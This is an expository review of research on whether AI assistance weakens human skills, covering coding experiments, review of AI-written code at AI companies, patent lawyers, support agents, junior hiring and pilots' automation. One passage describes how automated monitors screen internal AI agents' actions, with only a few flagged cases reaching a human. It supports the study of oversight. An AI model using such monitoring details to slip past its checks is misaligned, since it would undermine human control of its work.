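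The AI group saved little time in return. They averaged about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Those four may have had less practice with Trio than the AI users, which makes their group's higher quiz score more impressive.

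Shen and Tamkin had found a larger gap (1.7 SD) in a pilot with 20 other people. People without AI in that pilot had lost time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the main study gave everyone syntax hints. Two earlier pilots had failed because 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could watch recordings of people's screens. Many online experiments have no such check, so their groups "without AI" may include quite a few people who used it, which would tend to hide a real difference.

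### Learning from errors

The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice with errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

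Programmers learn more from some errors than from others. A misspelled name is quick to fix and has nothing to do with Trio. But in Python, calling an asynchronous function only creates an object, and the function runs when the programmer puts the word "await" in front of the call. A programmer who forgets the word gets a warning that the function was never awaited, and has to work out why nothing happened. In doing so, she learns something that the quiz asked about. People without AI ran into many more errors of this kind.

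The explanation is believable, but Shen and Tamkin didn't plan the comparison of question types in advance or randomly assign anyone to make errors. People without AI also spent more time writing code, which could have taught them the same things. Nine AI users typed out the assistant's code by hand and scored about the same as the nine who pasted it, which counts against the idea that typing helps by itself.

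If the explanation is right, better assistants will make the problem worse because developers will see fewer errors to learn from. Bainbridge similarly argued that in automated plants, the operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice.

The AI users had a fair idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had read the explanations more closely. The Turkish students who practised with a chatbot did not suspect that they had learned less. Perhaps professionals are better at judging how well they know a library, or perhaps the AI users noticed the gaps because they had just taken a hard quiz.

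### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
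| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are too small to rank. Individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average of four people could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The order of the bottom three groups means very little, and the 86% figure comes from two people.

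Combining the groups is more informative. The 12 people in the top three rows, who mostly asked the AI for explanations, averaged 69%, while the 12 in the bottom three, who mainly wanted it to write or fix code, averaged 33%. This 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 12 people in each combined group, but it is a little inflated because Shen and Tamkin divided the six groups into high-scoring and low-scoring ones after seeing their results.

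But a more serious problem is that participants chose how to use the assistant. The four people who kept asking it to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. Asking for repairs may have kept them from learning. Or they may have been lost from the start, in which case they would have asked for more help, taken longer and done badly on the quiz whatever tool they had. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

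The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored as well as the average developer without AI and took slightly less time. This agrees with the results for hints in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment and in the randomized Turkish experiment. Together, these results suggest that developers who ask for explanations and write the code themselves lose little, though it is less clear whether they gain anything.

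### What the quiz leaves out

The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. The gap may soon close if a developer goes on to use Trio every week, and it doesn't matter if they never need Trio again. Participants got a flat $150 and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards, which may have made it more tempting to let the assistant do the work.

The quiz also tested knowledge that a reviewer needs, but not reviewing itself. In a debugging question, the code is short and people know it contains a fault. A developer checking an AI's work may have to read several hundred lines without knowing whether anything is wrong. But she can also run the program, read the documentation and take her time. Someone with a low quiz score might therefore test the program and find a fault that a high scorer missed by skimming the code.

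A more direct experiment would be to plant faults in AI-written code and count how many of the faults developers find. The developers would already have worked on the same project for some months, half mostly by hand and half mostly with AI.

GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the study appeared, and participants used it through a chat window. By 2026 many developers used coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, which edit files and run code themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because asking a chat assistant a question takes some thought, while developers can often just give an agent the task.

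### When an agent edits the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that explained syntax and supplied a few generic lines but refused to write the program. Both ran on GPT-4.1. As expected, students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

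Each student then answered 12 questions that an AI model had written about her own program. She couldn't look at the program, apart from short excerpts in some of the questions.

| Question about one's own program | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
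| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where students with the agent did little better than chance. This gap mostly reflects memory, because people remember what they have typed. A developer looking for a bug doesn't have to rely on that memory, because the code is in front of her. The question about purpose is closer to what a reviewer does, because students could see the code they had to explain. Students with the agent were 23 points behind on that question.

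Predicting what a change to a program would do is even closer to checking code, and the two groups did about equally well on those questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, although both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. With so few students, the true difference could be as large as 17 points in either direction. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that agent users lost all grasp of how their programs worked.

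The agent's programs were also longer. Their JavaScript files, which held most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the programs students made with the chatbot. Balepur and colleagues still found a clear gap in understanding after adjusting for how complete each program was, but a longer program is harder to remember even if it is no more complete.

For the last part, the researchers took the agent away and gave all the students 20 minutes to add another way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button to their programs, with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. They scored 4 points higher on average, but the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

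Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. They estimate that having better code to build on gained the agent's users about 18 points, while understanding that code less well lost them about 20. These figures come from a statistical model rather than a randomized experiment, because researchers can't assign understanding at random. If the estimates are roughly right, developers lose little overall from weak understanding as long as the AI's code is good, but they do lose when the code is bad, which is when they most need to supervise it.

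Among students who used the agent, those who already knew more about web programming understood their games considerably better than those who knew less, but did not build better games. An employer who saw only the games might not notice the difference in understanding.

Careful reviewing may have helped a little. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through by typing their next request. But the careful students had also known more to begin with, and they still scored lower than the students with the chatbot, who averaged about 84%. One student rarely reviewed anything, despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

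In one programming experiment that found no loss, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and let half of them use an AI code generator. Those who had used it were no worse at modifying programs by hand. They did slightly better on a test a week later, though this could be due to chance. After each task in which they could generate code, these learners had to change a program themselves, which may be why they kept up. Balepur's students had no such exercise before they answered questions about their games.

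### Who reads the code at AI companies

Unlike students and people new to a library, most developers at AI companies already know how to program well. They also delegate far more to AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures of 75% or more for OpenAI and Google.

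The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, but it also has Claude check every proposed change for bugs. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

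Some staff at AI companies say they have already stopped keeping up with the code. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who thinks people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it for them.

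These remarks come from a handful of people and circulated because they were striking. They show that some researchers at leading companies work this way, but not how many. Someone who has stopped reading code may still understand the system. Senior engineers have long known how a program fits together without reading most of it. They could rely on the colleague who had written each part to explain it, but now they often have to rely on a model instead.

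Developers at Anthropic read less of the code partly by design. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a list of steps by which companies adopt AI, and places Anthropic on the third. Bodkin and colleagues describe this step as an automated process in which people intervene only for exceptions. Cherny says the company is working towards the fourth step, in which Claude starts most of the agents.

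Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its research it delegates to Claude. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it wants other companies to publish their own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and it works fully autonomously in none of it.

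Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. An engineer who studied every line and one who glanced at the final chart would count the same. The 26% therefore measures how much people delegate, but not how well they supervise.

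The figure is also rough. Anthropic estimated it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Still, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for measurement error alone to explain.

People see very little of what the agents do while they work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened each action before it happened, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated checks. About 50 cases a week reached a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so a subtle mistake in an experiment could go unnoticed.

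### Fewer comments per line

Companies don't publish how closely their staff read AI-written code, but many AI projects are open source, so anyone can see how people review changes to them. Most of these projects are on GitHub, where a contributor proposes a change and other people can comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the program. Bodkin and colleagues collected the changes to 2,135 AI projects from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

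Regular contributors submitted almost three times as much code at the end of this period as in early 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of proposed changes carried some trace of AI, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. The true share must be higher, because several tools leave no trace.

In June 2026, a person other than the author reviewed about 79% of changes without traces of AI, about the same share as in early 2024, and 71% of changes with traces of AI. This difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. It seems to come from certain projects that handle many changes, rather than from a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

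Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each of which had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Newer projects account for much of this fall, since the share in June 2026 was still 44% in projects that were active throughout.

The biggest change was in how much reviewers wrote. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for changes without traces of AI and 1.4 for changes with them. Changes had also become much longer, so the drop does not by itself show that reviewers were paying half as much attention or less. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures also allow a comparison per change.

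| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 370 | 600 | 770 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Review comments per change fell by about a quarter, and AI-assisted changes received as many comments as others. Comments per line fell mostly because there were more lines. Some of the added lines may not need review, because the count includes automatically generated files and code copied from other projects. If the rest is ordinary code, reviewers are leaving somewhat fewer comments on much more code.

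The data can't establish whether AI caused the decline in comments, though it is an obvious possible cause. By October 2025, comments per line on changes without traces of AI had already fallen by 28%, when few changes carried any traces. Either many developers were using AI without leaving traces, or something else had changed in how these projects work. Bodkin and colleagues have no figures for the year and a half in between.

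### What fewer comments could mean

A review comment shows that someone noticed something, but we can infer very little from the lack of one. A reviewer may read a clean change closely, understand it and have nothing to add. An automated reviewer may have caught the obvious mistakes first, or the code may have improved. Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. A reviewer can also approve 700 lines without reading them, or post an AI-written comment under their own name.

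Bodkin and colleagues accept this. They think a falling rate is a reason to investigate, but that a steady rate doesn't prove people understand the code. They propose that independent auditors question developers directly about their work, and they use the figures partly to argue for such audits.

Even so, the same amount of review probably leaves people with less understanding when AI wrote the code. If a developer writes a change by hand and a colleague reviews it, two people have thought about it, and even without a review the author has. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it properly. In June 2026, 29% of the accepted changes with traces of AI had no formal review by anyone other than the person who submitted them. Some of those submitters will have studied the code carefully, but others may have copied in the requirements and accepted all the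 edits at once, as most students with an agent did in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

The number of comments also doesn't measure the reviewers' experience. Most engineers who checked AI-written code in 2026 had learned to program by writing and repairing code themselves, much as Bainbridge's operators had run their plants by hand. A newcomer who has mostly directed agents could leave just as many comments but find fewer faults.

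## Do professionals keep what they gained at work when the AI is withdrawn?

Some professionals keep at least part of what they gained. In a three-month trial, experienced patent lawyers who had worked with an AI assistant later reviewed patents better without it than experienced colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used the assistant did no better, on average, than juniors who had not. Customer-support agents kept part of their gain when their assistant broke down. The result for junior lawyers matters most for supervision, because they will have to take over from the seniors. AI may also reduce the number of juniors being trained.

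### Three months with a patent assistant

The claims in a patent application define what competitors may not copy, and a single word can matter a great deal. Suppose an inventor has designed a chair joint held together by a screw. If the claim uses the word "screw", a competitor may be free to use a bolt. "Fastener" covers both, but it is also more likely to cover something someone else had already invented, which would make the claim invalid. Lawyers learn to make such choices over years of drafting.

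The economist David Autor and six Google researchers studied what AI does to this kind of judgment in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Under the trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), about two thirds of the lawyers were to get a specialised AI tool and training in how to use it, both for the researchers' tasks and for their daily work. The rest would work as usual. In the main task, lawyers used an inventor's notes, drawings and main claim to write five to eight further claims and a detailed description, and then corrected two sample drafts. Experts who didn't know which lawyers had used AI scored the results for qualities such as technical accuracy and legal strength.

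AI improved the patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The lawyers estimated that it initially saved them only about 10 minutes out of 112, according to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, and by day ninety the saving could have been due to chance.

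Finally, all the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. *Human Advancement* (2026), an issue of The Signal, a newsletter on AI and work, reports that those who had worked with the assistant scored 0.32 SD higher on average than those who had not. Senior lawyers, with at least seven years' experience, gained 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers had gained the most while using the assistant, but they showed no average gain without it. Their scores also varied more, with more good performers and more poor ones.

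This test is closer to supervision than most tests in earlier experiments, because a reviewer has to find what is wrong with somebody else's draft. Three months of working with AI made experienced lawyers better at it, which is encouraging.

For the juniors, "no gain" means that those with the assistant learned about as much as they would have without it, because the juniors without it also had three months of ordinary practice. The trial therefore didn't find that AI held juniors back on average, though the wider spread of results suggests that it helped some and harmed others.

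The juniors may have gained a little. If seniors gained 0.45 SD and juniors gained nothing, about 70% of the lawyers would have to be senior for the overall gain to be 0.32 SD. If half were senior, the juniors would have gained about 0.19 SD, which is too small to detect in a trial of this size. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished, so there may have been as few as 15 juniors in the group without AI. Chance could account for much of the difference between seniors and juniors, so the average gain is more reliable than that difference.

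Google paid for the trial, and the firms draft patents for Google. Autor also holds a three-year fellowship there, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*. These ties are a reason for some caution about the average gain, but less about the juniors' result, which does not make the tool look good.

Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise to turn AI's help into lasting skill. A senior who would have written "screw" but sees that the AI wrote "fastener" can ask herself which is better, and may learn something either way. A junior with no view of her own may just accept "fastener". But the seniors may also have learned from the training that came with the tool, or from the tool's critiques of claims, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

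### When the assistant breaks down

Customer-support agents are a harder case for this theory because the least experienced benefited most. *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a software company that gradually gave 5,172 agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and skills. The least skilled and least experienced resolved 30% more, while the most skilled got slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

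Agents kept part of their gain when the assistant went down. Outages are a good natural test because they come without warning and no manager chooses who loses the tool. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse after losing their assistant in the same way, but they had used it for only about ten minutes, while many of the agents had used theirs for months. The agents also had a customer waiting for an answer, so they could not skip the problem.

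Brynjolfsson and colleagues link the lasting gain to following the assistant's advice, which suggests that agents learned from the suggestions they used. The students in Turkey who copied answers had the opposite result. However, agents' productivity during outages doesn't show how much they understood. An agent can remember which steps usually fix a login problem without knowing why they work, and would then not know what to do when those steps fail. A short outage also can't show how much of the gain would remain after a year without AI.

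Emma Wiles and colleagues got a less favourable result at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants did data-science tasks better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when the AI was withdrawn. They were working outside their own field, and a consultant who has an AI write her analysis has little reason to learn how the analysis works if she doesn't expect to do another.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), twenty professionals with different levels of expertise used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less. The study is small, and nobody was tested without AI afterwards, but one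 would expect the experts to learn something from working this way.

### Why the agents may have learned more

Support agents deal with similar problems many times a week, so an agent who sees the same suggestion for the tenth time has probably started to remember it. Consultants doing data-science tasks outside their field don't get that repetition, and neither did Shen and Tamkin's developers, who spent an hour with an unfamiliar library.

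The agents also find out quickly whether a suggestion was good, because the customer tells them. A patent lawyer may wait a year or more for the patent office to object to a claim, and by then she may not remember why she chose the wording. Drafting with AI for three months gives her plenty of examples but almost no feedback of this kind, unless a senior colleague reviews the drafts with her.

Another difference is how much of the method people can see in the AI's output. Like a worked example, a good support reply shows nearly everything an agent needs to copy, such as which question to ask first and which setting to change. A patent claim doesn't show the reasons for choosing a word like "fastener", so a junior can read a hundred good claims and still not know how to write one. Cover letters also show most of what makes them good, and in an experiment, people who practised writing them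 with AI improved more than people who practised alone or got feedback from professional editors.

Prior knowledge seems to matter most when the AI's output doesn't show the method. Senior patent lawyers can then work out the missing reasons themselves. When a reply spells out the steps, even a new support agent can follow it. This would explain why experience helped the lawyers keep their gains, even though the newest support agents gained the most from their assistant.

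No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the law students in the Minnesota trial don't fit the pattern. They had no repetition or feedback, yet those who had used AI later applied the law better without it (though they could consult their AI-assisted memo). A trial could test part of the explanation by giving some junior patent lawyers an assistant that explains each choice of wording, giving others an assistant that only supplies the text, and then taking both assistants away.

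### Ide's model of lost apprenticeships

All these studies are about people who already have the job. Companies may also hire fewer beginners if AI can do the work beginners used to do. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model of how this would affect tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't easily write down and mostly learn by working with someone who has it.

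In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and then 20 years as experts. Production requires an expert's knowledge and some routine work, and either a novice or a machine can do the routine work. Novices accept low wages because they learn from the experts they work with. When a novice becomes an expert, her skill equals that of the best expert she met or the quality of her own best idea, whichever is higher.

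When machines get cheaper, experts replace novices with them and earn more. But the novices then meet fewer experts, so they know less when they become experts themselves, and the next generation has less to learn from them. An expert who buys a machine doesn't bear this loss, and novices have no savings to pay for their training. The market therefore automates more entry-level work than is best for society. In the worst case, so little knowledge passes between generations that growth stops.

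Ide derives a formula for the loss of growth, in percentage points a year:

Loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth in output per person (2% a year), and a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on knowledge rather than from new ideas (65%). θ describes how widely experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years).

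If machines take over 30% of entry-level tasks and θ is 0.5, x^(1/θ) is 0.65 squared, or 0.42, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.42 is 0.87. The square root of 0.87 is 0.93, so output after each generation is 93% of what it would otherwise have grown to. It grows by 39% in 20 years instead of 49%, which means annual growth is about 0.35 percentage points lower. If machines take over only 5% of the tasks, the reduction is 0.05 points.

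Even small losses accumulate over time. In the 30% case, Ide assumes that AI also gives output a one-time boost of 7%. Slower growth cancels this gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend heavily on θ, which he takes from earlier growth models. In the 30% case, the loss would be only 0.07 points if θ were 0.25, but 0.7 points if it were 0.75. Ide also leaves out new ideas that AI might produce, and assumes that companies use AI only to replace novices and that all entry-level work teaches them something. He concedes that some tasks are too menial to teach anything. A trainee probably learns little from renumbering the exhibits in a lawsuit, so a company that automates this task first loses less than the formula implies.

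AI can also pass on knowledge. The customer-support assistant had learned from the company's best agents, and its suggestions gave newcomers some of their know-how. Ide extends the model to include such assistants and finds that they help experts who learned too little as novices, but also give novices less reason to learn.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, predicts a different hiring pattern. In this model, companies hire fewer juniors until about 2027, then come to prefer them because juniors with AI can do work that used to require more expensive seniors. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, which become scarcer. The typical firm runs short of seniors from 2032, even though juniors make up a growing share of its staff.

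If this is right, a recovery in junior hiring would not show that the next generation of supervisors will be able to do the job. But the model assumes that such skill comes only from unassisted practice with something at stake. That fits poorly with the results for senior patent lawyers, who got better at unaided review while working with AI. The dates also deserve little weight, because nobody has measured how fast AI takes over tacit work.

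### Are companies training fewer juniors?

The best data on young workers come from American payroll records, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have analysed. Catrinescu reports that in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations since November 2022. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

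Young people's employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the others, so about half of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere rather than lost jobs. This matters for Ide's model because novices who find work in other fields still learn from experts there, so the loss of knowledge may be concentrated in fields such as software instead of slowing the whole economy.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek report on the research, says the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or allow for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive.

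The 100 largest American law firms hired 4,613 new graduates in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*, a Swedish report on the legal job market. Nearly half of the associates (lawyers below partner) whom firms hired that year came from another firm. A firm that hires from a competitor gets a trained lawyer without having to train one, but this doesn't increase the total number of trained lawyers.

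Yet Daily Maverick's *AI is shifting the landscape for legal graduates* (2026) reports that American law graduates of 2025 had the second-highest employment rate on record, partly because there were fewer of them. Large American firms also choose most of their new graduates a year or two before they start, so they made many of the 2025 hiring decisions when AI could do much less legal work. Retha Beerman, who heads knowledge management at a South African firm, thinks AI may be a "red herring". She points to economic pressures and to clients who now do the simpler work themselves.

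Junior lawyers who do get hired may also learn less. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with 16 leaders of large commercial firms. Trainees used to develop their judgment by doing large amounts of document review and research, much of which AI now does. The researchers are less concerned about the loss of this routine work than about firms giving juniors harder work before they are ready.

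Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers’ judgement* (2026) reports on a LexisNexis survey of nearly 900 British lawyers. In the survey, 72% named legal reasoning and argument as the biggest gap in juniors' skills, 69% pointed to weak checking of sources, and only 2% thought that AI strengthens learning. These are opinions, and without earlier answers to compare, they can't show that juniors have become worse.

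Realtid reports that associates at law firms now do much of the checking of AI's work. This could be good training, since reviewing other people's drafts is a large part of a senior lawyer's job. But in Autor and colleagues' trial, three months of working with AI did not, on average, make juniors better reviewers than three months of ordinary work.

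## Have automation and AI weakened the skills of pilots and doctors?

Researchers know more about how automation affects pilots' skills than about how language models affect those of lawyers and programmers, because airline pilots have worked with automation for decades longer. In a simulator, experienced pilots could still fly a jet by hand, but many lost track of the route or were slow to deal with a faulty instrument. The evidence on doctors comes mostly from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. After Polish doctors began using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

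### Sixteen pilots without their computers

On a modern airliner, a flight director calculates how to steer and shows the pilots, an autopilot moves the controls, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the plane's position and moves on to each new leg by itself. Another system monitors the instruments and warns the pilots of failures.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots could do without cockpit automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator into an airport that most had never used. All had practised flying by hand early in their training, but only two still sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

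The pilots flew fairly well by hand. On the way to the airport, they strayed from an assigned speed or altitude somewhat more often than when they used the autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a busy moment in which they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 14 of 64 cases.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to use radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 remembered how to tune in a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in identifying the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum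 altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly turned off the failure warnings and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Strayed off altitude or heading, or nearly stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
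| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was and acting in time. When the airspeed readings failed, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following what the computer was doing, and so had lost the skill. But some people may simply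 be less attentive, and would make more errors even if they had never used a computer.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment can't prove that they were once better. An older study partly fills this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures had become significantly worse. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

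The simulator flights were also harder than ordinary ones, because the co-pilot carried out orders but had been told not to point out problems. On an ordinary flight, a co-pilot might have caught many of the errors.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude, so they could have missed smaller declines in how precisely pilots fly.

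Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly a difficult task by hand. An examiner judged that a significant share flew poorly, and their performance depended on how much they had recently flown by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who land much less often. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the radio beam that guides a plane down to the runway. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

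These pilots were not randomly assigned to their fleets, and long-haul aircraft are usually larger, so some of the difference may have other causes. But the findings are fairly consistent. Pilots who rarely fly by hand can still land the plane, but less precisely, which Casner and colleagues call "rustiness".

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had a failure much like the airspeed fault in Casner's simulator. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots in their thirties were flying. One of them pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It fell into the Atlantic about four minutes later, and all 228 people on board died. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*,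 the nose was still pointing 16 degrees up and the plane was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute when the recorded data ended.

The co-pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that the chief investigator said they never understood that the plane was in a stall. According to the French investigators, the co-pilots' failure to understand what was happening and the breakdown of their teamwork made each other worse until there was a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

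It is unclear whether the co-pilots in the 2009 Air France crash had lost a skill they once had, although the accident is a common example of what automation does to pilots' skills. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots' poor training* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) quotes the investigators' finding that there was no convincing evidence that the skills "had been correctly developed and maintained", which covers both never-skilling and deskilling. The cockpit also had no direct display of the wings' angle to the oncoming air, which would have helped the crew recognise the stall. In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots responded to the first stall warning by lowering the nose, which is what the Air France crew needed to do.

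The investigators made 25 new safety recommendations, including better simulators and more realistic exercises, according to Flying magazine. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Later that year it adopted a rule that requires simulator training in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. American rules already limited pilots to six months without flying on instruments, but such a limit does little to preserve the manual skills of a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

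More hand-flying would mainly exercise the skill that had lasted best in Casner's experiment. Training for failures is closer to what the pilots did poorly, but it may need to be more varied than the training they had received. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures.

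### How an autopilot differs from a language model

An autopilot holds the heading, altitude and speed the pilots have set. When it can't continue, it usually disconnects and sounds an alarm, so the Air France crew knew immediately that they had to take over. A language model writes a new answer to each request, and its wrong answers can look like its right ones. A lawyer gets no alarm when an AI assistant misreads a contract. Pilots can also check the computer's route against a published chart, but people often ask a language model for an analysis because they don't have one already, which leaves them nothing similar to check the answer against.

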